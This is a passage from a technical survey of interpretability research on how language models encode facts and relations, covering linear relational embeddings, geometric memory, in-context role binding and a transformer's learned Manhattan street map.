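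If the short lists for subjects and answers have 50 entries each and there are 8 shared matrices, the network has

4,096 × (50 + 8 + 50) + 50 × 8 × 50 = 462,368

parameters. Networks with fewer than a million parameters reproduced the facts better than separate decoders did. Overlap in meaning explains only part of this, because the original 47 relations have few properties in common and still compressed well.

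The comparison needs some care because Christ and colleagues trained their networks on the correct answers, while the 788 million numbers came from derivatives at eight examples per relation and gave the right answer only 41% of the time. On subjects left out of training, the networks for the 79 relations were right about 42% of the time, compared with 30% for always guessing a relation's most common answer. Much of the compressed network's success is therefore on facts that were in its training data.

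They also tested whether the network could produce a decoder for a relation left out of its training. It succeeded only when the new relation was so close to a familiar one that their decoders were practically interchangeable. The network did better on arithmetic, reaching 96% on new relations after training on ones such as "number plus 6" and "number times 9". Arithmetic relations follow a regular pattern, and a dataset can cover them densely. Relations between real things are much more varied, and 79 of them may be too few to reveal whatever pattern connects them.

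### Why some attributes are linear

Merullo and colleagues suspected that linear maps form for facts that appear often in a model's training data. They studied GPT-J and OLMo, a family of models with public training data, using 24 factual relations. For the OLMo models, they counted how often each fact's subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, across about 2 trillion tokens. The average count for a relation correlated at 0.82 with the causality of its LRE. Counts of subjects alone and objects alone correlated less strongly, at 0.66 and 0.59.

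Causality was typically above 90% once subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. This held whether a relation reached that count early or late in training. A model may still state the facts correctly below that count. For example, stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the constellation correctly 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked.

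Rohweder and colleagues propose instead that an attribute is linear when it is already prominent in the subject's activation before the model reads a question. In OLMo-3-7B, the LRE for a country's capital matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time, and the LRE for a person's father only 7.5%. To measure prominence, they used the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for". They computed Jacobians for eight other entities of the same type and used them to turn the subject's activation into a ranking of words. The ranking uses no information about the relation. They then found the rank of the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. The last column of the table converts their scores into ranks.

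| Relation | Faithfulness | Subjects per answer | Median rank of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a city | 89% | 1.3 | 3 |
| Capital of a country | 87.5% | 1.0 | 7 |
| Sport of an athlete | 95% | 63.6 | 17 |
| Instrument of a musician | 89% | 85.5 | 52 |
| Continent of a landmark | 92% | 189.4 | 270 |
| University of a person | 59% | 1.3 | 24,000 |
| Father of a person | 7.5% | 1.0 | 5,100 |
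| CEO of a company | 5% | 1.0 | 32,000 |

Across 28 relations, prominence and faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation was weaker in six other models, between 0.43 and 0.69. In three of the seven models, converting the subject's activation into words predicted faithfulness better than prominence did, though in one of them the difference was negligible. The measure is also sensitive to how the prompt is written. In Qwen3 8B, adding a line break before the prompt raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.66.

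The number of possible answers explains some of the exceptions. A landmark's continent is easy to get right because there are few continents, even if the continent isn't what the landmark is known for. Parents and CEOs are hard because almost every subject has a different answer. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) found that the range of possible answers also helps predict how well a probe can recognize which relation a sentence expresses. The university result is partly an artifact of scoring only the first token. For 54 of the 91 people, the model's answer began with "University", so the LRE could match it without identifying which university.

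Some failures occur before recall, when the model confuses the subject with something better known. For Rolf Thommessen, listed as an actor, the top-ranked word piece was "whistlebl". Rohweder and colleagues trace this to the law firm Thommessen, which is known for whistleblowing services. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the model produced associations with computer-controlled machining, or CNC. These errors are evidence about how the model interprets names, but only weak evidence about how it connects facts once it has identified the right entity.

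Frequency and prominence are probably related. If texts often mention a country together with its capital, the capital should become prominent in the country's activation. In OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness correlated at only 0.46 with how often subjects and objects appeared together, so prominence was the better predictor. Rohweder and colleagues counted whole documents and measured faithfulness, while Merullo and colleagues counted training sequences and measured causality, so 0.46 and 0.82 aren't directly comparable. Both studies are correlational, and neither trained a model on more mentions of a fact to see whether a linear map would form.

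### Storing a subject as the sum of its attributes

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such maps should exist. On an older view, a model works like a lookup table. Each subject has an arbitrary vector, and the network's weights store a separate association for every fact. The number of weights would then have to grow in proportion to the number of subjects times the number of relations.

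In their alternative, the subject's vector already contains its attributes. Miles Davis's vector is a sum of one vector for "trumpet", one for his birthplace and so on, with each relation using its own part of the space. The MLP only has to select the part relevant to the question, which it can do with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If the question adds a large negative number to every part except the one for instruments, only the instrument gets through. This selector works for any musician, so it doesn't need to grow with each new fact.

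Ravfogel and colleagues proved that vectors with

6R log N + 1

entries are enough. The logarithm means that doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed number of entries. This is possible because, as in superposition, the vectors only have to be almost at right angles. The facts still take up space, but they are in the subjects' vectors and not in the MLP.

They then trained small one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, a network that could learn its own subject vectors needed 128 dimensions to memorize everything, while one with fixed random vectors needed 512. They also froze a trained network, made up new facts and calculated subject vectors that encoded them as sums. The network answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so its MLP had learned a general way to select attributes and had not just memorized the original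 facts.

The theory also predicts that a model with too few dimensions will mix up a subject's attributes, because the parts for different relations overlap and the selector can't separate them. In networks with 24 to 48 dimensions, 78% to 84% of the errors were the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected from random errors. The equivalent in a language model would be giving a musician's birthplace when asked what instrument they play.

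A network that retrieves single attributes efficiently can't necessarily combine them efficiently. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in a single pass, a network of this kind needs either a large lookup table or subject vectors that already contain the answers to all two-step questions. With 16 relations, each subject would need 256 answers instead of 16. If the network can first write down the wife's name, the original 16 are enough.

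The evidence from real language models is weaker. In five models with up to 14 billion parameters, linear probes could predict the output vector of the right answer from the subject's activation. On a benchmark of facts from Wikipedia, the probes ranked the right answer first about 54% of the time in the three models tested, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy was highest well past the middle of the network, which fits the idea that enrichment builds up the sum layer by layer. But Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed the selector by intervention only in their small networks. Those networks learned random facts, whereas real attributes, such as a person's birthplace and native language, are correlated.

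### Differences between methods, models and phrasings

A relation without a good LRE may still have a linear code that the LRE method missed. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) compared LREs with a linear probe trained to reproduce the probability a model gives each possible answer. It tested four properties of whole sentences rather than facts about entities: language, tense, subjectivity and truth. LREs came close to the trained probe only for truth. The probe also found linear codes for tense in both models tested, and for language in Llama 3.1 8B.

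For the language attribute, the probe's agreement with the model (F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.98 for Llama but 0.62 for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained mostly on English. Phrasing also affected Gemma more. Asking about the language in Spanish or Italian instead of English lowered Gemma's scores by about 12.5 points, while only Italian noticeably lowered Llama's, by 6.7 points. Changing the possible answers from "True" and "False" to "Valid" and "Invalid" or "Yes" and "No" also affected Gemma's results, especially in early layers. Hernandez and colleagues had found that phrasing made little difference for facts in GPT-J, where four ways of asking for a capital gave faithfulness scores between 84% and 87%.

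Static word embeddings also have some of this linear structure. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) found that grammatical relations between words, such as singular and plural, were almost perfectly linear, while encyclopedic relations were much less linear. The language models RoBERTa and ModernBERT were generally more linear than GloVe's static embeddings. As with maps, word associations seem to account for part of the structure, and the network's processing adds to it.

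### Shared codes and uneven coverage

The shared attributes count against the idea that a model stores every fact separately. If each city's location had its own arbitrary code, a single direction for "located in France" could not classify new cities and change the model's answers about them. The interchangeable decoders are similar evidence for different types of entity, because the model encodes the country of a dish much as it encodes the country of a city.

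An application of LREs called the *attribute lens* suggests that a model sometimes fails to use an attribute it has stored. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the sentence again. The model gave the true answer only 2% of the time. But when they applied the relation's LRE to the subject's activation, such as the one at "England", the true answer ranked first 54% of the time. The activation therefore often contained the right answer even though the model didn't output it.

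The uneven coverage suggests that knowledge is not integrated throughout a model. About half of the relations in the original study had no robust linear map, and the gaps are largest for rare facts and for facts about particular people. A model may therefore have well-connected knowledge of countries and sports but isolated facts about parents and executives. Its answers alone would not reveal the difference, since Ravfogel and colleagues' networks with random vectors also memorized their facts perfectly.

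But a missing LRE is weak evidence of fragmentation. The model may use a code that is shared but not linear, or one that becomes linear in a layer the researchers didn't test. One-to-one facts also leave little to share. Thousands of landmarks can use one direction for "in France", but hardly any two companies have the same CEO, so even an ideally organized memory might need a separate entry for each. Such a fact would be connected to the rest if the model could get from the executive to the company as well as from the company to the executive. An LRE maps only from subject to answer, so even a perfect one wouldn't show whether the model has the reversal curse.

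A shared code also connects entities to an attribute without necessarily connecting that attribute to others. After an edit that changed the maker of Siri from Apple to Google, GPT-J wrote that Siri had become a huge success "within Google Maps". The edit may have spread to a related fact, but the model had just written "Google", and that word alone could have led it to mention Google Maps. Hernandez and colleagues scored only the first token after each edit, so their causality scores don't measure whether the model's other stored information about Siri also changed.

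## How relations among entities are organized in activations

A direction for "in France" can connect Paris and Lyon to the same country without encoding how the two cities relate to each other. But much of what people know concerns relations between things, such as one person being another's grandmother, one road leading to another, or dogs being a kind of mammal. A model can learn such relations during training and store them in its weights. It can also get them from a prompt, in which case the weights stay the same and the relations exist only in the activations it computes for that text. Researchers have found organized structure in both cases, but it behaves differently in each.

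### Categories in the output layer

Category membership is a simple case of a stored relation. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with a fixed *output vector* for that token. Park, Choe and colleagues looked for categories among these output vectors (*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, 2024). They started from the premise that adding a vector for "animal" to the final activation should make every animal word more likely without favoring mammals over birds. That requires the difference between the mammal and bird vectors to be at right angles to the animal vector.

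In two dimensions, for example, animal could be (2, 0), mammal (2, 1) and bird (2, −1). Each narrower category is the broader one plus a refinement. Mammal and bird point in similar directions because both contain the animal vector. The difference between them, (0, 2), is perpendicular to the animal vector, so adding that vector raises the scores of both groups equally.

Park and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2B on 593 categories of nouns and 364 of verbs from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The held-out 30% scored close to the predicted value of 1 along that vector, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. Results for Llama 3 8B were similar.

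They also calculated the effect of moving the final activation from "plant" toward "animal". On average, the odds of an animal word over a plant word rise by a factor of about 170, while the odds of a reptile word over a mammal word hardly change. For individual pairs of reptile and mammal words, however, the odds often rise or fall by a factor of three or more. Both effects depend only on the output vectors and are the same for any sentence, so the calculation doesn't test how earlier layers handle categories.

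A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that much of this geometry would appear anyway. Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues rescale the space so that the output vectors vary equally in every direction, which pushes the vectors toward right angles. Suppose six tokens have vectors at exact right angles. We put three of them in a made-up category, "blegg", and call the first of these a "lant". If a category's vector is the average of its members, then

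blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and lant − blegg = (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0).

The two vectors have a dot product of 0, so the nonsense hierarchy passes the test. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the right angles are only approximate, but the critics produced similar plots from random categories and from untrained output vectors.

Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked baselines and added several. Shuffled vectors still gave right angles between a parent category and its child categories, because the parent and child shared words. When the researchers drew separate samples of words for the parent and the child, the right angles disappeared from the shuffled data but remained in the real data. Sibling categories such as mammals and birds also had similar vectors only in the real data. The hierarchy in the output vectors therefore seems genuine, although right angles alone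 are weak evidence for it.

The hierarchical geometry of concepts may come from ordinary word statistics. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* applies the same eigenvector theory that explains maps and timelines. As an example with invented numbers, suppose four words form two sibling pairs, and each word has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its sibling and 0.2 with the other two.

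| Flower, tree, bird, fish | Eigenvalue | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.9 | Nothing |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.1 | Plants from animals |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | Flowers from trees |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0.5 | Birds from fish |

The broadest division has the largest eigenvalue after the constant pattern, so it becomes a leading direction, and finer divisions come after it. The paper found this order in word2vec embeddings and in Gemma's output vectors. A model can therefore have a hierarchy of categories without a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

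This geometry also differs from knowledge about the members of a category. Park and colleagues' method covers only the last layer and single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that it therefore can't represent the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. The method doesn't test whether a model that learns something new about mammals will apply it to dogs, either.

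### Facts learned one at a time

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues tested more directly whether separately learned facts become connected (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, 2025). They trained transformers from scratch on a graph, a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges. Each edge is one fact, and the network learns to output a neighbor when given a node.

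The main graph has many arms of equal length branching out from a root. One arm might run from the root through A, B, C and D to its tip, E. Given E, the network must output A, the first node on the arm. It has learned that A is next to B and B is next to C, but for the arms used in the test, no training example contains both A and E.

This task is very hard for a lookup table with arbitrary vectors, which the researchers call an *associative memory*. Getting from E to A takes four lookups in a row. If training gives feedback only on the final answer, the network has to find the right sequence of operations, and the number of candidate sequences grows exponentially with the length of the arm.

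In a *geometric memory*, nodes on the same arm have similar vectors, so the network can find A in one step by picking the root's neighbor whose vector is closest to E's.

The researchers trained networks on all the edges and on the first node of 75% of the arms. On the remaining arms, the networks did far better than chance, with up to 100% accuracy, even when graphs had up to 50,000 nodes and arms had up to 10 steps. Mamba, a different kind of network, also succeeded. In both, the vectors of a tip and the first node on its arm were closer to each other than to the vectors of nodes on other arms. The networks failed when the researchers froze the nodes' vectors at arbitrary values, which suggests that success depended on arranging the vectors.

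This layout formed even when the researchers trained networks only on edges, with no path-finding. This bears directly on fragmentation, because a network that stored each edge in isolation would have nothing in its memory to mark A and E as belonging together. These networks learned the edges one at a time and still ended up with a relation that nobody had stated. However, they needed further training to use the layout. The researchers had to train them to find the first node for some of the arms before they could do so for the others.

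Long-range relations can come from local ones because of how a graph's eigenvectors behave. Let A be a matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighboring nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Its ℓ-th power, A^ℓ, gives the number of ℓ-step routes between each pair. A^ℓ has the same eigenvectors as A, but each eigenvalue λ becomes λ^ℓ. For example, eigenvalues of 2 and 1 become 1,024 and 1 after ten steps. The leading eigenvectors therefore describe how nodes are connected over long distances, and vectors built mainly from them place distant nodes on the same arm close together.

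Compression could explain why the leading eigenvectors dominate in word embeddings. Noroozizadeh and colleagues ruled out the simplest version of that explanation for their networks, which had enough room for a lookup table. On small graphs, wide networks could learn the table in two training steps, while a layout took about 100. The layout still formed without weight decay or dropout, two techniques that discourage memorizing. In a simplified two-layer network, they traced the dominance of the leading eigenvectors to the training objective itself, but they do not explain why it arises in transformers.

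These networks were trained under favorable conditions. They saw every edge of a closed graph, and on the large graphs they needed each edge in both directions to avoid the reversal curse, whereas ordinary text often states a fact in only one direction. The researchers also describe earlier results on combining stored facts in natural language as mixed. A geometric memory recalls facts only approximately and may suggest connections that don't exist, and editing one fact may disturb others.

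In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) used text closer to natural language. They gave language models descriptions of how places in a simulated city lie relative to each other, as an observer on the ground might report them. The models could then correctly state relations they had not been given, and their internal representations matched the city's real layout. The models also learned from descriptions of journeys which roads connect, and used this to plan routes. The correct answers about new pairs of places are more informative than the matching layout, which could come from word associations alone, as it does in static word embeddings.

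### Names and roles in a family tree

When relations appear only in the prompt, the model has to organize them without changing its weights. The original arms-and-root task put a new graph in each prompt, and networks trained to predict the next token failed even on tiny graphs. Large language models can handle short prompts about more familiar relations, and *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) examines how they do it.

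The experiments used 11 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. Each prompt stated two relations among three entities, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and then asked about a relation that followed from them. The 14 settings included family trees, age comparisons and biological interactions. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters answered reliably in most settings, without examples or extra training. They did as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they weren't relying on knowledge of particular names.

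Qin and colleagues compared two hypotheses about how models represent relations among entities. Under *attribute tagging*, the model adds "has mother Alice" to the activation at "Beth". This resembles how models seem to store facts, where an entity's activation contains its attributes and a linear relational embedding can decode them. Under *identity-structure binding*, the model represents the relations as a structure of roles, separate from the names, and attaches a name to each role.

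To choose between these two explanations, they mixed activations from two prompts. The second prompt described the same family structure with other names: "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". In every layer, they replaced the Alice prompt's activations at the first "Beth" with the second prompt's activations at the first "Eve". Then they held these mixed activations fixed and asked the model questions. If the activation at "Eve" contains the tag "has mother Daisy", the model should name Daisy as Eve's mother. If it contains only Eve's name and a role, Eve should take Beth's place in Alice's family.

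The table includes a third possibility, that the model records word order. The mixed prompt would then read "Alice has daughter Eve; Beth has daughter Carol".

| | Eve's mother | Eve's daughter | Alice's granddaughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute tagging | Daisy | Not given | Not given |
| Order of the words | Alice | Not given | Not given |
| Names bound to roles | Alice | Carol | Carol |
| Models' answers | Alice | Carol | Carol |

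The second and third questions are decisive because nothing in the mixed activations links the name "Eve" to Carol. The second statement still contains "Beth". The models could answer these questions only if both statements referred to the same role, the middle person in the family, and that role now had Eve's name. The results were similar in all 14 settings for every model that could do the task.

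The role and the name combine by simple addition:

activation(name, role) ≈ name vector + role vector.

This predicts that the difference between two roles is the same for any name. The researchers measured that difference using one name in two prompts. Then, in a prompt about a new family, they added it to one person's activation and subtracted it from another's. In most settings and models, the model answered as though the two people had swapped roles. Such a code is shared in the same sense as the direction for "in France", but it applies to people who appear only in the prompt.

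### Links or a map

A model could represent a structure of roles in two ways. It might store each stated relation as a separate link and combine the links when a question requires it. Or it might compute each person's place in the family as it processes the text, so that Carol's activation already places her two generations below Alice. The second would be closer to a map, since any relation could be read from it directly.

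Qin and colleagues tested this with a prompt that differed only in the first relation, "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", which makes Carol Alice's sister. They took the activations for the second statement from this prompt and put them into the original prompt, where Carol is Alice's granddaughter. If Carol's activation encoded her relation to Alice, the model should call her a sister. The models mostly still treated her as the granddaughter, so they must have combined the first link from the original prompt with the second link from the altered one. In some conditions, mainly with family trees, the answers did shift toward "sister", and the researchers don't know why.

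Researchers could also change a link in one direction without changing it in the other. Attention finds information at earlier tokens by matching *keys* and then copies the corresponding *values*. To answer a question about Beth, the model first uses her name to find her role and later uses another role to find a name. These two steps use different key-value pairs, and only a few of the pairs matter. When the researchers changed the values that link Alice's role to her name, models identified Daisy as Beth's mother but still identified Beth as Alice's daughter.

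No single family tree fits both answers. As with Lewis's beliefs about Princeton, each question draws on information that is consistent by itself. The researchers created this inconsistency deliberately, and the unedited models gave consistent answers. But the experiment shows that a model can represent a family as one structure and still use separate entries to answer a question and its inverse, so changing one entry leaves the other unchanged.

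### A grid of entities and relations

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied longer texts that give the same entity several relations, such as "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm" and "Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin". They numbered the entities and the relations in the order the text introduces them, so each city has two coordinates, an entity number and a relation number.

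| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

Partial least squares with two to five directions predicted both numbers almost perfectly from the activations at the city names in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Plotted along the best two directions, the activations formed a grid, with one direction for the entity and the other for the relation. The grid appeared in five subject areas and with varied wording, and was clearest in the middle layers.

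The researchers then moved the activation at a name such as "Berlin" to 10,000 points across this plane and asked the model to complete the analogy "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to ___." The score for "Berlin" was highest when its activation was in its own cell and fell smoothly as the activation moved away. Pushing activations within the plane sharply reduced accuracy, while pushing them in random directions had little effect. The researchers also shifted the relation number of the example city (here "Perm") by one, which lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the answer the new relation would require.

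These interventions are good evidence that the model uses the grid to look up answers. The coordinates contain little about the world, though, because "entity 2, relation 2" could mean Jose's home in one text and a brush's country of design in another. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) also describes models as addressing facts by their order of mention. The family roles in Qin and colleagues' study could be the same kind of numbers, since their prompts always introduced the three people in the same order. Their experiments ruled out codes for the position of each token, but numbering the people as first, second and third would give the same results. Such a scheme helps a model handle new names, but it doesn't connect the facts in the prompt to what the model learned about Berlin in training.

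### One relation, several questions

Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, tested whether a model given two facts in a prompt represents both or only the one that the question asks about. The study used three small models, GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each prompt stated the colors of two people, as in "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", and then asked about one of them. Shu varied both colors and the person in the question, which gives eight combinations. Part of the activation depends on each color separately, and another part depends on how the two colors combine. The second part can be isolated by coding the colors as +1 and −1, so that their product is +1 when the two people have the same color and −1 when they differ.

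In the middle layers, the part that followed this product was mostly the same whichever person the question named. This common component accounted for 94% of that part in GPT-2 Small, 87% in Qwen2.5 and 82% in Llama 3.2. A single direction found with one set of names captured 80% to 89% of the common component for new names. When the prompts also gave shapes, the relation between the colors was about as strong whether the question was about colors or shapes, so the models kept track of relations that weren't needed to answer the question.

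The same relation can affect the output in opposite ways. After removing the common component, Shu put back a version from other prompts, which brought the models' preferences closer to their original values than a reversed or random vector did. But in Qwen2.5, adding the same vector at the same strength helped the model choose the right color in one type of prompt and hindered it in another. The effect depends on how later layers respond to the vector in each prompt. So even when questions share a code, a model may not use it the same way for all of them. These results also cover only a simple relation, whether two colors match, and three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters each.

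### Layouts that models fail to use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between encoding relations and using them. They randomly assigned unrelated words to the cells of a 4 × 4 or 5 × 5 grid and gave the model the words along a long random walk between neighboring cells, without mentioning the grid. They also arranged 16 or 25 words in a line and listed pairs of neighbors in the prompt. They tested three Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 13B.

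As the walk went on, the distances between the words' activations came to match the distances between their cells. Within one prompt, the models had built a layout of normally unrelated words. The models then had to give a valid next word in two settings, each tested with 1,000 random assignments of words. When the walk was part of the model's own unfinished answer, the models reliably continued it. When the walk was in the user's message and the model had to start a new answer, they struggled. The layout was equally good in both settings, and a longer walk didn't solve the problem.

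In a second task, the model had to use the layout to apply a new rule. After the walk, the prompt gave up to 10 examples of the rule, such as "go from each word to the one two cells below it", and then a new word. The best results were about 40%, on the 4 × 4 grid. When the rule moved only one cell, part of the score may come from guessing, because a model could get about 30% on a grid by naming any word that had appeared next to the given one.

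When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models got more than 75% on the 4 × 4 grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. A better explanation is that the layout had not fully carried over to where the model needed it, since the activations for the same words matched the grid less well in the examples of the rule than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations *inert*. They also fit the definition of fragmented knowledge, because the model can use the grid to continue the walk but not to answer another question about the same cells.

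These failures are compatible with the success on family trees. Qin and colleagues' prompts state every relation in words, and the models answer by following one or two links. In the walks, no sentence states the relation "two cells below", so the model has to work out the grid before it can apply the rule. If models mainly store links and combine them when needed, a layout in their activations may reflect which words occurred near each other without the models using it to answer.

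Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, might avoid the problem by describing the grid in words. Lepori and colleagues tested the leading commercial reasoning models of the time on the second task. The models had some success, but even the best were not reliable.

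## An accurate internal street map with navigation errors

Lepori and colleagues could compare the layout in a model's activations with the model's failure to use it. Researchers who see only a model's answers have to infer whether it lacks an accurate layout or fails to use one, and they can be wrong. For example, one group studied a transformer that gives directions through Manhattan and concluded from its mistakes that it had no accurate map, but another group later found one in its activations.

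### Learning streets from taxi directions

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network could learn a street map from directions alone. The researchers took the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides and represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination, a list of moves such as "N", "NW" and "E", and an end-of-ride token. The examples never named the intersections in between.

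They trained a separate transformer on each of three datasets: shortest routes (120 million tokens), shortest routes after randomly changing the distances to imitate traffic (1.7 billion), and random walks (4.7 billion).

For all three models, between 96% and 99% of routes between new pairs of intersections were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. The models' most probable next move was nearly always legal. A linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the models' activations at least 91% of the time.

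These checks came from research on board games. In the best-known example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers on transcripts of Othello games. The models almost always chose legal moves, and probes could recover the state of the board from the models' activations.

Vafa and colleagues argue that legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. They imagine a game in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board. They prove that a model has recovered the whole system if its predictions are legal in every possible situation, but a model whose predictions are almost always legal may have recovered very little.

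### Tests that the models failed

Their alternative tests compare longer sequences of moves. The *compression* test uses two partial routes that reach the same intersection and are heading for the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so the model should accept the same ones. The *distinction* test uses routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the model recognizes which continuations are legal after one but not the other. Its precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and its recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

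The researchers also forced detours. At some steps, they replaced the model's move with another legal one, either a random one or the one to which the model assigned the lowest probability ("adversarial"). The last two columns of the table show the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | 10% random detours | 75% adversarial detours |
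|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

Finally, they drew the map that each model's routes implied. They sampled routes for 6,400 pairs of intersections and traced them on the real street map. When a route included an illegal turn, their algorithm added a new street in that direction, choosing the one that made the most later moves legal. Even the map from the model trained on random walks had streets that crossed over others and a "northwest" street that left its intersection heading east.

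As a control, Vafa and colleagues added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors did not explain the tangle in the model's map. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map".

However, the control didn't rule out that the model had a correct map but lost track of its location on it. The model's errors would then cluster in difficult situations, and one mistake about its location could lead to several wrong turns. This is hard to distinguish from a faulty map using routes alone.

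### Intersections and streets in the activations

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, analyzed the activations of the 48-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on random walks. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the activations from rides that passed through it and subtracting the average over all intersections. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activation.

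At layer 18, this method was correct 99.7% of the time overall, and at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections. The directions also encode geography. A linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers changed the position encoded in its activations. Suppose the taxi is at X, just south of its destination, so it should go north. From another intersection, T, the destination is one move east. At the token for the move that brought the taxi to X, the researchers subtracted the direction for X from the activation and added the direction for T. If the model uses the encoded position, it should now predict a move east.

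In 200 such scenes, the model made the right move for T 93% of the time with the edit. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when the researchers used the directions of random intersections instead. In a larger test, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94% of the intersections. This is good evidence that the model uses the encoded position, which some philosophers require for representation.

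A list of intersections is not yet a map, because the model also has to encode how streets connect them. The researchers first converted each intersection's average activation into scores for the eight possible moves. This gave exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. The scores reveal which streets leave an intersection but not where they lead, so two further tests looked for the connections:

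- In the *steering test*, they inserted one intersection's direction into a short prompt, gave the model a move, and measured which intersection's direction grew the most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%.
- In the *probing test*, they trained one linear probe for each of the eight moves to predict the next intersection from the activation. At intersections excluded from the probes' training, the predictions were right 89.2% of the time, even though they included moves that the taxi didn't make.

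The probing test by itself is weaker evidence than the steering test. The activations encode location and much of Manhattan is a regular grid, so a probe might learn roughly how far one block north is and pick the nearest intersection. The steering test uses no trained probe, so the connection between the two intersections has to come from the model.

### Locating the taxi and choosing a direction

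To use a map, the model has to track the taxi's position, which it computes mostly from its own earlier estimates. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the position information from all earlier steps of rides with 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the six most recent positions restored it to 91.7%. Removing information about the earlier moves barely changed the accuracy.

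The model also has to choose among legal moves. Its activations contain what the researchers call a *goal compass*, a plane in which the angle corresponds to the direction of the destination. The angle was typically within about 18° of the true direction. When the researchers set the angle to a direction they chose, the taxi headed that way, with a median error of about 18° over up to 12 moves.

A model can have a good map and still fail to reach its destination. Removing the compass left more than 99% of moves legal, but for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94% to 23%.

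### From a weak position signal to an illegal turn

The model stores its intersections in superposition. It has 4,516 intersection directions, but 244 dimensions contain 90% of their variation. Each direction is on average 48° from the most similar other direction, so an activation that encodes one intersection also partly matches others.

The strength of a match is the length of the activation along an intersection's direction. If the position signal for the true intersection has strength *s*, a direction at angle θ to the true one has a match of *s* × cos θ. The table gives matches for two values of *s*, with numbers chosen to resemble those in the study.

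| Position signal | Match, true intersection | Match, similar intersection (cos θ = 0.67) | Match, less similar intersection (cos θ = 0.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 | 335 | 190 |
| Weak | 240 | 161 | 91 |

Suppose unrelated activity in the network adds 160 to the match of the less similar intersection. With a strong signal, that match rises to 350 and the true intersection still wins. With a weak signal, it rises to 251 and beats the true intersection's 240. Thousands of intersections compete, so an unlucky addition to one of them isn't rare.

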